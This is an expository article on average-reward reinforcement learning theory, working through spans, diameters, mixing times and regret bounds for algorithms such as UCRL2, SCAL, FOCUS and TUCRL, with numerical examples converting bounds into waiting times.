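Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.5 per step, or move to a better place. Moving earns 0 for ten steps and then 1 per step. The agent can return in one step, so neither choice is permanent. Over h steps, where h is at least 10, staying earns 0.5h and moving earns h − 10, so moving is better only if h is above 20. In a 15-step test, staying earns more (7.5 against 5), but in a 100-step test, moving does (90 against 50).

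The optimal span here is 10, because starting in the old place loses ten steps of reward at 1 per step. The gains of the two policies differ by 0.5, and 10/h is less than 0.5 exactly when h exceeds 20, so the general bound gives the true threshold.

With discounting, staying is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and moving is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so moving is better if γ is above 0.933, which corresponds to a horizon of about 15 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 stays. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never moves, even if it knows every probability and reward exactly.

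At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward. Its regret is zero when measured only along its own path, as Jaksch and colleagues observed of such greedy policies. But in this example it earns 5,000 over 10,000 steps, while a policy with the best gain would earn 10,000.

If the new place gave a reward of only 0.51 per step, moving would not earn more in total than staying until after 510 steps, but staying would lose only 0.01 per step in the long run. A test with a horizon of span/ε may therefore still pick the wrong policy, but that policy's gain will be within ε of the best.

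### What the reductions assume

Researchers use this argument to turn average-reward problems into discounted ones, for which they have better algorithms. However, a very long horizon magnifies errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Zurek and Chen (2025) bound the loss in gain, up to constants and logarithms, by the sum of three terms: (1 − γ) × span, √((span + 1)/n) and 1/((1 − γ)n), where n is the number of samples of each action in each state. With a span of 50 and a million samples, a horizon of about 7,100 steps makes each term about 0.007. At a horizon of a million steps, the last term is 1, which makes the guarantee worthless.

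Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the surplus logarithms. They set the horizon using n and an upper limit H on the span, and they bound the loss in gain by 802√(H log(8SA/δ)/n), with S states, A actions and failure probability δ. Setting this bound equal to ε, solving for n and substituting into their formula for the horizon gives 802H/ε, which is again proportional to span/ε. The number of samples is proportional to span/ε², and they prove that no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor over all environments with a given limit on the span.

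The formula's constants matter when planning a test, and Zurek and Chen say they did not try to reduce them. With two states, two actions, a span of 50, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 83 billion samples for each action in each state. The theorem is useful for predicting how the requirement grows, for example that a span ten times as large requires ten times as many samples, but not for deciding how many samples to collect.

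It also assumes a weakly communicating environment, a known reward function, and a simulator that can try any action in any state. The simulator is a strong assumption because it means the learner doesn't have to wait for rare states to occur. Knowing the span is less essential, because the 2025 algorithm chooses a horizon from the samples. Planning without discounting also works, but its guarantee depends on the diameter instead of the span.

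Other recent work relaxes some of these conditions:

- **Fixed data.** *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) applies the reduction when the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Its error bound depends on the span of the policy that the learner is trying to match.
- **Uncertain dynamics.** *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends it to policies that must perform well under the worst transition probabilities in a given range. The span of that worst-case problem replaces the ordinary one, and one version of the algorithm does not need to know it.
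- **Constraints.** *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* divides a run of T steps into blocks of T^(1/3) steps, so 100 steps each for a million-step run. The agent must keep a second quantity, such as a safety score, above a threshold. The paper assumes that an optimal policy with the same gain from every state exists and that the learner knows the relevant spans. Neither follows from the environment being weakly communicating.

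### Slow mixing in large environments

All these horizons depend on a span or mixing time that may grow with the environment. In 2021, Riemer and colleagues studied continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps learning through a long series of tasks. They argued that this growth does occur and that it makes small tests a poor guide to large problems.

Their theorem concerns "scalable MDPs", families of environments that grow while at least one region keeps an interior, meaning states from which the process cannot leave the region directly. They prove that the mixing time of the optimal policy grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states. If that power were 1/2, an environment with 100 times as many states would take ten times as long to mix.

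The reasoning is that larger regions take longer to leave, and long stays slow down mixing. But a region with many states can still be quick to leave if every state is within two steps of an exit that the process readily takes. Someone applying the theorem therefore needs to check that larger regions take longer to leave in their environment.

Riemer and colleagues draw three corollaries about what they call myopic bias, which arises when a learner changes its policy before it has seen the long-run effects:

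1. A learner that evaluates a policy from complete runs has to wait about one mixing time for an unbiased estimate. As the environment grows, the frequency of unbiased improvements falls to zero.
2. Many learners instead update the value of a state from their current estimate for the next state, a technique known as bootstrapping. If they don't wait long enough, those estimates still describe older policies, so the same limit applies.
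3. Improvement steps based on bootstrapping guarantee progress on the short-lived part of a policy's value, but not on its long-run part.

The last corollary needs a qualification. Under the paper's assumptions, a learner that knows the exact bias of every state under its current policy cannot lower the gain by switching to the actions with the highest reward plus expected next bias. This is because the change in gain is the long-run average of the new actions' advantages over the current policy, and none of these is negative.

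The gain can fall when the improvement step uses discounted values. In the example above, suppose the agent always moves to the better place and γ = 0.9. Staying one step before moving is worth 3.64, while moving at once is worth 3.49, so the improvement step switches to staying, which halves the gain from the old place.

The demonstration of the bias used an agent trained on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid in which any of the 1,000 cells could be the goal. The agent earned 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, so random movement averaged 0.5 per step. Across runs, the number of goals varied from 1 to 1,000 and the time between changes of goal from 100 to 10,000 steps. Each agent trained for 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 300 random seeds.

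An agent with one goal learned it almost perfectly. Performance fell as the number of goals rose to 30, then recovered. The paper attributes the recovery to the growing similarity between new goals and old ones. With many goals and long intervals, the agent did little better than random movement.

This myopic failure came from updating only on the current goal, not from discounting. The agent used γ = 0, which is the best choice here because every useful step earns an immediate reward. At the longest interval, training contained only one goal, so the poor results there reflect missing data as much as a flaw in the learning method.

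They then measured mixing times for policies trained by other researchers, on seven Atari games and five simulated robots from the Mujoco physics engine. The tasks followed one another in random order, and the policy switched to match each task. The time needed to estimate the average reward to within 10% grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, in tests with two, four and six games. It also grew in proportion to the time between task changes, which ranged from 1,000 to 30,000 steps.

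A common benchmark in continual learning has six tasks of 50 million steps each. Riemer and colleagues extrapolate to this benchmark and estimate about 5 billion steps for a 10% error and 15 billion for a 5% error. The extrapolation goes more than 1,600 times beyond the longest interval they measured.

The figures also combine the two kinds of error. Their definition of mixing time uses expected reward, but the procedure tracks the rewards received during a run. Five billion steps contain 100 task periods and 15 billion contain 300, and which tasks come up is largely due to chance.

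If each task is an independent random draw, the starting task stops affecting expected reward at the first change. Even if that task gives twice the average reward, its effect on the expected average falls to 10% after half a billion steps. Most of the 5 billion steps are therefore probably needed to average out sampling noise. A tester who can run the six tasks separately and average the results avoids that noise, but an agent that must take tasks as they come cannot.

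One proposed remedy is to calculate the long-run distribution from a learned model of the environment instead of waiting for it to appear. In a small grid world with 16 rooms visited in a fixed cycle, a learner that did this had a regret of 0.062 per step after 100,000 steps, while a comparable version of Q-learning, a standard bootstrapping method, had 0.243. The calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row for every state, which is impractical for a game like Breakout.

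None of these results covers traps. They assume that every policy ends up in the same recurring set of states, so the process eventually undoes every mistake.

### Agents that keep changing

*Balancing Context Length and Mixing Times for Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Riemer et al., 2024) proves a relation between the length of history that a policy takes as input and the time needed to evaluate it reliably. Its experiments suggest that this relation matters for Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Memory affects evaluation time partly because an agent whose actions depend on its last 10,000 observations can still be reacting to its starting conditions 10,000 steps later.

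In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that a continual learner has no separate test phase because it is trained on everything so far and tested on everything that follows. They add that when an agent cannot return to earlier states, a high average reward may only mean that it was lucky to end up in a good region.

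The first objection holds even when every mistake is reversible. If an agent changes its policy every 1,000 steps and a reliable estimate of a policy's gain takes 38,000, no policy runs long enough to be measured. The tester can freeze the agent and measure one policy, but the result describes an agent that no longer learns. The relevant guarantee for an agent that keeps changing has to cover the reward it collects while it learns.

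## How to turn a regret bound into a waiting time

Regret bounds give this kind of guarantee because regret includes the loss from every step, even the learner's mistakes. If regret after T steps is at most c√T, the average loss per step is at most c/√T, so it falls below an acceptable level ε after a waiting time of (c/ε)² steps. With c = 50 and ε = 0.01, that is 25 million steps. The difficulty is mostly in c, which depends on the size of the environment and on one of the measures of recovery time.

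### Learners that need the mixing time

The first algorithms with a finite waiting time in general MDPs took a mixing time as input. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes one of them, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). E3 treats a state as known once it has tried the actions there often enough to estimate where they lead. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it computes two plans for the next τ steps, where τ is the mixing time supplied as input. One plan maximizes reward within the known states, and the other tries to reach an unknown state.

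Kearns and Singh prove that either the reward plan does nearly as well as the best policy that mixes within τ steps, or the exploration plan has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state. Since there are finitely many states, exploration eventually ends, and the learner then has to earn good rewards for long enough to make up for its early losses.

The R-max algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) achieves the same with a single plan. It assumes that every action it has not tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever, and plans τ steps ahead on that assumption. If the plan uses only familiar actions, its predicted reward is accurate and close to the best available. Otherwise the learner soon tries an unfamiliar action and gains data about it.

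Both guarantees hold with probability 1 − δ after a number of steps polynomial in τ, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the environment. Some dependence on τ is unavoidable. In an example by Kearns and Singh, one state gives no reward and leads with a small probability Δ to another that gives a reward forever. There is only one action, so even an agent that knows the environment perfectly waits about 1/Δ steps for its first reward.

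A polynomial bound can still be enormous. R-max treats an action in a given state as familiar after about (4NτR/ε)³ tries, where N is the number of states, τ the mixing time and R the highest reward. An environment with a diameter D of 100 can have a mixing time of about D/ε, or 10,000 steps for ε = 0.01. With ten states and R = 1, R-max would then have to try every action in every state about 6.4 × 10²² times. Kearns and Singh acknowledge that their bounds are far too large to show that E3 is practical, although they expected implementations to do much better. Jaksch and colleagues point out that because the bounds grow with 1/ε³, these results imply at best a regret proportional to T^(2/3).

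If τ is unknown, the theorem still holds with the increasing guesses described earlier. The runs up to and including the correct guess together take at most τ times as long as the last of them. Every later run is near-optimal, because a policy that settles within τ steps has also settled after any longer period. Enough later runs therefore outweigh the bad early ones. Brafman and Tennenholtz calculate that this takes a million later runs when the true mixing time is 10,000 and the tolerance is 0.01.

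Kearns and Singh's example shows why the learner can't tell when to stop raising its guess. If Δ is 0.0001, the learner will typically receive a reward of 0 for thousands of steps, as it would in an environment that had permanently settled at 0.

As the guesses grow, the time needed to compute a plan eventually becomes exponential in the true mixing time. Brafman and Tennenholtz do not consider this a serious problem, because the learner performs well for a very long time before then and may detect that it knows the entire environment. This is a fair defence of the algorithm's performance, but nobody can use it to calculate the waiting time, which depends on the unknown mixing time.

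### UCRL2 step by step

UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010, needs only the numbers of states and actions and an acceptable failure probability δ. It works in episodes, and each episode has four steps:

1. The learner counts how often each action has led from each state to each other state. From these counts it estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards.
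2. It sets limits on how wrong the estimates may be. After N tries of an action by step t, the true reward may differ from the estimate by √(7 log(2SAt/δ)/(2N)), and the transition probabilities, added up over all next states, by √(14S log(2At/δ)/N). Every MDP within these limits counts as plausible, and with high probability the true one is among them.
3. Among all plausible MDPs, it looks for the one in which some policy achieves the highest gain.
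4. It follows that policy until it has taken some action in some state as often in this episode as in all earlier ones together. The count for that action has then doubled, and a new episode begins.

The optimism in step 3 makes the learner explore. If the chosen policy collects as much reward as the optimistic model predicts, the policy does at least about as well as the best one. If it collects less, the learner is spending time where the model is wrong and gathering data that correct it.

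There are infinitely many plausible MDPs, but a method called extended value iteration searches them efficiently by treating the choice of MDP as part of the choice of action. It starts with u₀(s) = 0 for every state and repeats

uᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ { r̃(s,a) + maxₚ Σ p(s′) uᵢ(s′) },

where r̃ is the highest plausible reward and p ranges over the plausible transition probabilities. After i rounds, uᵢ(s) is the most that an agent could expect to earn in i steps from s if every uncertainty worked out in its favour. The best p is easy to find. The method adds half the permitted deviation to the probability of the state with the highest u and removes the same amount from the states with the lowest. It stops once all states gain nearly the same amount from one round to the next, because that amount is then close to the optimistic gain.

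The limits in step 2 are wide. With ten states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, a million steps spread evenly give each action 10,000 tries in each state. The permitted deviation is still 0.53, so the optimistic model can add 26 percentage points to the probability of jumping to the best state. A repair that really succeeds 1% of the time could succeed 27% of the time in the model.

The doubling rule limits the number of episodes to SA log₂(8T/(SA)), or about 1,630 in a million steps for this environment. Keeping this number small matters because the learner may be in a state that is bad for the new policy when the policy changes, and in the proof each change adds up to D to the regret bound.

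### Where the proof uses the diameter

When the true MDP is plausible, the optimistic gain is at least the true best gain, apart from a small computing error. So the regret in an episode is at most the amount by which the optimistic model overestimates the learner's reward.

Wrong transition probabilities cause an overestimate only if they shift probability between states of different value. If the probabilities are off by d in total and the values uᵢ differ by at most some span, the prediction is off by at most d × span/2 per step. The proof now needs an upper limit on a span that belongs to the optimistic model, not to the real environment. Jaksch and colleagues get it from one inequality:

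maxₛ uᵢ(s) − minₛ uᵢ(s) ≤ D.

The optimistic model's span is at most D for the same reason the true optimal span is. The optimistic model may use the true transition probabilities, so an agent in it can also travel from the worst state to the best in at most D expected steps, missing at most 1 unit of reward per step.

The remaining step is to add up the errors. They shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the learner gathers data, and their sum over all visits is at most a constant times √(SAT). The limits on the transition probabilities contribute another factor of √S, and the inequality contributes a factor of D. If the diameter is infinite, the inequality gives no limit. Fruit and colleagues designed their algorithm TUCRL to solve this problem.

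### From the bounds to two numbers

With probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for every T above 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A T log(T/δ)).

A corollary converts this regret bound into a waiting time. The average regret is at most ε whenever T is at least 4 · 34² · (D²S²A/ε²) · log(34DSA/(δε)).

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a limit for all learners. For any algorithm, and for any S and A of at least 10, D of at least 20 log_A S, and T of at least DSA, there is an MDP of that size and diameter in which the expected regret is at least

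0.015 · √(D S A T).

*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) uses a similar construction, which shows where this limit comes from. Its hard environment consists of S/2 copies of a machine that is either Working, with a reward of 1, or Broken, with a reward of 0. Breakdowns and repairs each have a probability of about 2/D. One repair action in one copy succeeds slightly more often than the others, which are all equally good. The learner has to find it among nearly SA/2 candidates, and a single successful repair takes about D/2 steps.

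Suppose a problem has ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, and the acceptable average regret is 0.01. DSA is then 10,000, so the lower bound on average regret is 0.015 × √(10,000/T), which falls to 0.01 at T = 22,500, or about six hours at one step per second. In the corollary, with δ = 0.05, the factor in front of the logarithm is 4.6 × 10¹⁴ and the logarithm is about 20, so the guarantee holds only after 9.4 × 10¹⁵ steps, or about 300 million years at the same rate.

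The lower bound of 22,500 steps means that no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss of 0.01 per step within 20,000 steps on every environment of this size and diameter. A particular environment may take less time, because the bound comes from an environment designed to be hard. A learner that already knows most of the transitions may also need far fewer steps. The bound doesn't show that any algorithm can meet the target at 22,500 steps.

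UCRL2 may reach the target much sooner than 9.4 × 10¹⁵ steps, but the theorem provides no evidence that it will. Solving the regret bound directly, without the corollary's simplifications, gives 4.5 × 10¹⁵ steps. Before about 3.4 × 10¹¹ steps, the bound is larger than T, so even a learner that never earned any reward would satisfy it. The theorem therefore provides no support for a deployment lasting a billion steps.

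Even after the full waiting time, the guarantee bounds only the average loss over the whole run. If the best gain is 1, an average loss of 0.01 over 9.4 × 10¹⁵ steps allows 94 trillion steps with no reward, and the bound does not determine when they occur.

The waiting times differ by a factor of 4 × 10¹¹. A factor of D × S, here 1,000, comes from how the two bounds grow with the environment, and the remaining factor of 400 million comes from constants and the logarithm. Better rates can therefore remove only a small part of the difference in this example. They matter more in larger environments, because doubling the diameter doubles the lower figure but slightly more than quadruples the upper one.

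Jaksch and colleagues give a faster guarantee when the best policy is clearly better than the rest. If its gain exceeds the second-best gain by g, expected regret grows only with log T, and the main term is 34²·D²S²A·log(T)/g. Counting only this term, the waiting time for g = 0.1 falls to about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. The bound has a further term that depends on how long individual policies take to settle. Also, a learner that hasn't yet found the best policy cannot know g.

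All this assumes that the environment does not change. If it changes ℓ − 1 times, UCRL2 can restart on a schedule, which keeps its regret to at most 65·ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A log(T/δ)). Setting the schedule requires knowing the number of changes in advance. With nine changes, the waiting time in the example is about 4 × 10²⁵ steps.

### Replacing the diameter with the span

UCRL2's bound contains the diameter D because the optimistic model can have any span up to D, even if the true span is small. Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm REGAL avoids this dependence on D. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the span from each plausible MDP's best gain and picks the MDP with the highest result. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most proportional to the true span times S√(AT).

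The change also extends the guarantee to weakly communicating environments, where the diameter may be infinite. Suppose a new machine earns 0.9 per step until it warms up and 1 per step afterwards, and it warms up with probability 0.01 at each step. It never becomes cold again, so the diameter is infinite, but the span is only 0.1 × 100 = 10.

Nobody can run REGAL in this form, because the right penalty depends on how often the learner will visit each state in the coming episode. Bartlett and Tewari therefore propose two variants. REGAL.C considers only MDPs with a span of at most H, and the user must supply an H at least as large as the true span. REGAL.D needs no such limit and finds the episode length by repeated guessing, but its bound has an extra factor of √S. Fruit and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof for REGAL.D, so its published guarantee is not safe to use.

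REGAL.C still required a search that nobody knew how to carry out. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave a workable version, SCAL, which limits the span of the values during planning. Like REGAL.C, SCAL needs H in advance, and the paper left open whether a learner could do without H.

Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, lowered the rate to √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound apart from logarithms. Their algorithm, EBF, uses the order of events to estimate differences in bias between states. If an agent acts optimally from one state until it reaches another, the reward it collects on the way, minus the gain for each step, equals on average the difference between the two states' biases. These estimates rule out many models that UCRL2 would keep in its plausible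 set. EBF requires H as an input, and there is no known efficient way to carry out its search.

Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, removed both obstacles. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, runs in polynomial time and achieves the same rate without needing the span as an input. It considers only spans up to T^(1/5), so the theorem applies only once T is at least the fifth power of the true span, which is 10 billion steps for a span of 100. The bound also contains a second term, proportional to span × S^(5/2)A^(3/2)T^(9/20), which grows almost as fast as the √T term and is far larger at first.

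Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculate how long such terms dominate. They call this the burn-in cost, the number of steps after which an algorithm's regret bound reaches the best possible rate. Their algorithm, FOCUS, greatly reduces it. The last column of the table applies their formulas, which omit constants and logarithms, to ten states, ten actions and a span of 100.

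| Algorithm | Regret grows with | Must the span be known? | Feasible to compute? | Best rate applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | D·S√(AT) | No | Yes | Never |
| REGAL.C | H·S√(AT) | Yes, an upper limit H | No | Never |
| SCAL | H·S√(AT) | Yes, an upper limit H | Yes | Never |
| EBF | √(HSAT) | Yes, an upper limit H | No | About 10²¹ steps |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span·SAT) | No | Yes | 10⁸⁰ steps |
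| FOCUS, span known | √(span·SAT) | Yes | Yes | 10⁶ steps |
| FOCUS, span unknown | √(span·SAT) | No | Yes | 10⁸ steps |

A better rate does not always mean a shorter wait. For an average regret of 0.01, with the diameter also at 100 and constants and logarithms left out, UCRL2's formula gives 10¹¹ steps, while PMEVI-DT's gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ because of its second term. FOCUS's gives about 10⁸, whether or not the span is known. The FOCUS figure indicates only scale, because constants and logarithms multiplied the waiting time by 94,000 in UCRL2's guarantee, and Zamir and colleagues do not publish these factors for FOCUS.

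FOCUS relies on the connection between discounted and average reward. It first bounds discounted regret, measured from the learner's current state, with γ = 1 − 1/T. In a weakly communicating MDP, regret against the best gain exceeds this discounted regret by at most (1 − γ)T times the span of the discounted values. The factor (1 − γ)T equals 1, and the span is at most twice the optimal span. The conversion fails if the machine has a trap. With a safe setting and no repair, the discounted value is 1/(1 − γ) = T in Working and 0 in Broken, so the correction equals T and the bound is useless.

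FOCUS also does better in predictable environments. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the learner knows the span, regret hardly grows with T and stays at about span × SA, or 10,000 in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zamir and colleagues prove that an algorithm that doesn't know the span cannot in general keep the part of its regret that dominates early on below about span² × SA. FOCUS achieves span × S²A for this part when the span is known. The proof uses two environments with very different spans and shows that no single algorithm can meet a stronger bound in both. At a tolerance of 0.1 and a span of 100, the formulas for FOCUS give a waiting time of a few million steps if the span is known and about 100 million if it isn't.

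The divide is even sharper in a related model, a Markovian bandit in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options whose changing conditions it can't observe. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) shows that regret can grow as slowly as log T if the learner knows an upper limit on the options' bias spans. Without that knowledge, regret must grow faster than log T for any algorithm that learns consistently across all such problems.

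### Are diameter bounds too pessimistic?

Suppose a queue has room for 20 jobs. At each step, a job arrives with probability 0.1 and, if there is one to finish, a job leaves with probability 0.2. Filling the empty queue takes 21 million steps on average, even if the operator accepts every job, while emptying a full queue takes an average of only 100 steps if the operator turns new jobs away. *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* (2024) notes that the diameter of such a system is the longer of these two times, so here it is 21 million. A regret bound based on the diameter therefore depends on how long it takes to fill the queue, even though nobody wants to fill it.

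Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023) prove a formal version of this objection in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*. They study a processor that serves jobs with deadlines. The learner chooses the processor's speed. Higher speeds use more energy, but a job that misses its deadline leaves the queue and incurs a penalty. The state is the number of jobs in the system, which changes by at most one at a time. The diameter grows at least in proportion to S^(S−2), which is 10⁸ for ten states and 2.6 × 10²³ for twenty. Yet a slightly modified UCRL2 has a regret of at most √(E₂AT), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where E₂ has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of states or the diameter.

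Two features of the queue make this possible. Waiting jobs expire on their own, so the queue tends to stay short even when the processor is idle, and Anselmi and colleagues prove that no policy makes long queues more likely than idling does. The learner therefore cannot get stuck in the crowded states. The process also visits those states very rarely, so they contribute almost nothing to the gain and rough estimates are good enough there.

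Using the span would have given a less alarming result. Anselmi and colleagues show that one more job in the queue changes the bias by at most 2·r·e^(λ/μ)·(1 + log s), where r is the highest reward, s the number of jobs, λ the arrival rate and μ the rate at which a waiting job expires. If λ = μ, adding up these limits for 20 states gives a span of at most about 317r.

The objection therefore holds when the diameter is large because some states are hard to reach, but not when it is large because a bad state is hard to leave. The machine with a repair probability of 0.000001 has a diameter of a million, and one breakdown lasts about a million steps. Whether a large diameter can be discounted depends on which pair of states produces it and which direction of travel between them is slow.

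The theorem also relies on details of this queue. The learner knows in advance which transitions are possible, and every policy visits every state. The theorem is good evidence that a huge diameter need not prevent learning, but its bound does not apply to a system that merely resembles a queue.

### A checklist for reading a bound

1. Find out which constant the bound contains and what stands next to it. Shihab and colleagues propose that two numerical coefficients are comparable only if everything else in the bounds matches: the type of guarantee (in expectation or with high probability), the measure of the environment, the logarithms, the smallest T and the prior knowledge required. Their own lower bound illustrates the point. They raise the coefficient from 0.015 to 0.0200, but only for at least 40 states, at least ten actions, a sufficiently large diameter and T of at least 25·DSA. At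 that T the bound on average regret is already down to 0.004, so the new coefficient does not help with a tolerance of 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.001, with 40 states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, it raises the minimum from 9 million steps to 16 million. Their coefficients go up to 0.0291 under stricter conditions, and none of them covers ten states.

2. Ask who knows the constant. UCRL2 runs without the diameter, but anyone calculating the waiting time still needs an upper limit on it. SCAL and EBF need a limit on the span just to run. If that limit is too low, the guarantee lapses, and if it is ten times too high, the leading part of SCAL's waiting time becomes a hundred times longer. Such a limit has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

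3. Identify the benchmark. UCRL2 and the span-based algorithms compete with the best gain over the whole run. E3 and R-max compete with policies that mix within τ steps, so a slower policy may earn far more. Their guarantees extend to environments with traps, but only because the benchmark becomes each policy's gain from its worst starting state. For a machine with no repair, that state is Broken and the benchmark is 0, which a learner meets even if it breaks the machine at once.

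4. Check the class of MDP, and how many states it really has. UCRL2 requires a communicating environment, the span-based bounds a weakly communicating one, and the queue result one in which every policy visits every state. All of them also assume that the learner can recognise each state and, except for the queue, their waiting times grow with the number of states. A controller that reads 20 sensors with ten levels each can face 10²⁰ states, and the lower bound then exceeds any feasible run unless the environment has some structure that the learner can use.

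## When some states cannot be reached or left

If some state cannot be reached from another, the diameter is infinite and a bound like UCRL2's gives no waiting time. This can happen because the list of states includes some that the learner can never enter, or because the learner can enter a state that it can never leave. Unreachable states do little harm if the algorithm allows for them. But getting stuck in a state may deprive the learner of all the reward it would otherwise have received, and no learning algorithm can rule that out in general.

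If the transition graph has a path back to the starting state from every state the learner can reach, then paths are missing only to or from states the learner will never see. Otherwise, a mistake may be permanent. Such a mistake is a trap if it lowers the best achievable gain.

### States the learner never sees

Designers often list states by combining every value of one quantity with every value of another. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, the state is a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. Some of these combinations are impossible. For example, the car can't be moving right at the left edge, because it would have had to pick up speed beyond the edge.

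UCRL2 fails when such states exist, because it follows the best policy in the most favourable environment consistent with its data. As Fruit and colleagues explain, the algorithm assigns the highest possible reward to a state it has never visited, and assigns every action the largest plausible probability of leading there. That probability shrinks as data accumulate but never reaches zero. Even if it is one in a billion per step, the agent in the optimistic model eventually reaches the state and then earns 1 per step forever. Gain ignores any finite delay, so every policy, good or bad, has a gain of 1 in this model. UCRL2 therefore cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. It keeps trying policies to reach the unreachable state, and its regret grows linearly.

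Their algorithm, TUCRL (Truncated Upper-Confidence for Reinforcement Learning), changes two things:

1. For each action in a visited state, it compares the number of tries (minus one) with √(t/(SA)), where t is the current step, S the number of states and A the number of actions. If the tries exceed this cutoff and none has led to an unvisited state, TUCRL sets the probability of going there to zero. Otherwise it stays optimistic about that action.
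2. It ends the current episode and plans again as soon as it enters a new state.

With ten states and ten actions, the cutoff is 100 tries after a million steps. If 100 tries of an action have never produced a particular transition, that transition's probability is below 3% with 95% confidence, so the learner should explore other parts of the environment first. The cutoff rises to 1,000 after 100 million steps, so the count for an action that the learner has stopped using will eventually fall below it, making the action worth trying again. If the cutoff didn't rise, the learner could stay in one part of the environment and never discover the rest.

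Fruit and colleagues prove that, with high probability, TUCRL's regret is at most a constant times

D_c · √(Γ S_c A T log(SAT/δ)) + D_c² S³ A log²(SAT/δ).

Here S_c is the number of states that the learner can reach, D_c is the diameter among those states, and Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any action in those states. The second term covers an early phase in which regret may grow linearly. In the earlier example, with ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, UCRL2's formula gave 10¹¹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the designer adds ten unreachable states, UCRL2 has no finite waiting time, while TUCRL's formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹¹ steps.

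An experiment on a simulated taxi showed the same contrast. The taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination define 500 states, 100 of which are unreachable from any starting configuration. UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task. When Fruit and colleagues removed the 100 unreachable states, the two algorithms performed about equally well. SCAL, which received an upper limit on the bias span, did better than TUCRL. All the algorithms used confidence intervals at 1% of their theoretical width, so the experiment supports the difference in how regret grows but provides no evidence about the theorem's waiting time.

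### The price of checking whether a state exists

In a smaller test with three states, one of them unreachable, TUCRL's regret rose in occasional jumps that came increasingly far apart. Each jump occurred in an episode when the learner again treated the unreachable state as possibly reachable. TUCRL's regret grew like √T, whereas SCAL's seemed to grow only like log T.

Fruit and colleagues prove that the slower rate is out of reach for any learner without prior knowledge, unless it accepts an enormous delay elsewhere. In their example, a learner in state x can either work, earning 0.5 per step, or search, earning nothing. Each search takes it to state y with probability ε, and at y it can earn 1 per step. If ε is 0, the learner can't reach y and the best gain is 0.5. If ε is positive, however small, the best gain is 1. The learner knows everything except ε. According to their Lemma 3, no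 algorithm can meet both of these conditions:

1. For every positive ε, its expected regret falls below T/6, and stays there, after a number of steps that is at most polynomial in 1/ε.
2. If ε is 0, its expected regret eventually grows no faster than some power of log T.

To prove this, let N be the number of searches the learner makes by step T if it has not found y. Nothing it observes before finding y depends on ε, so N is the same for every ε. (A randomised learner is a mixture of deterministic ones.) If ε is 1/N, all N searches fail with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is more than 1/3 once N is at least 10. In that case the learner has lost at least 0.5 per step, so its expected regret is at least T/6. To meet the first condition, it must therefore search more than 1/ε times within polynomial time for every ε, which forces N to grow at least as fast as some power of T. But if ε is 0,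 each search wastes 0.5, so regret also grows at least that fast, which breaks the second condition.

A learner that makes √T searches in T steps makes 1,000 in its first million steps, which gives it a 63% chance of finding y when ε is 0.001. If y is unreachable, those searches add 500 to its regret. A learner that limits its regret to 10 ln T when y is unreachable can make only 20 ln T searches, so it needs e⁵⁰ steps, or about 5 × 10²¹, to make 1,000.

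Fruit and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer the polynomial learning time when they can't have both, and these numbers support that conclusion. SCAL avoids this trade-off only because its user has ruled out some environments in advance. The span here is 1/ε, so with a limit of 1,000 SCAL can eventually stop trying to reach y, but its guarantee no longer holds if ε is positive but below 0.001. This obstacle is more basic than the one Zamir and colleagues found for learners that don't know the span, which increases early regret but doesn't change the √T rate.

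All this searching is tolerable because a failed search loses half a unit of reward and leaves the learner where it was. TUCRL's guarantee depends on that. The paper presents the algorithm as suitable for any finite MDP, including multichain ones, but it also assumes that the learner can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. An environment may therefore contain traps only if the learner can't reach them. This assumption excludes a machine with a safe setting and no repair, because the learner can go from Working to Broken but not back.

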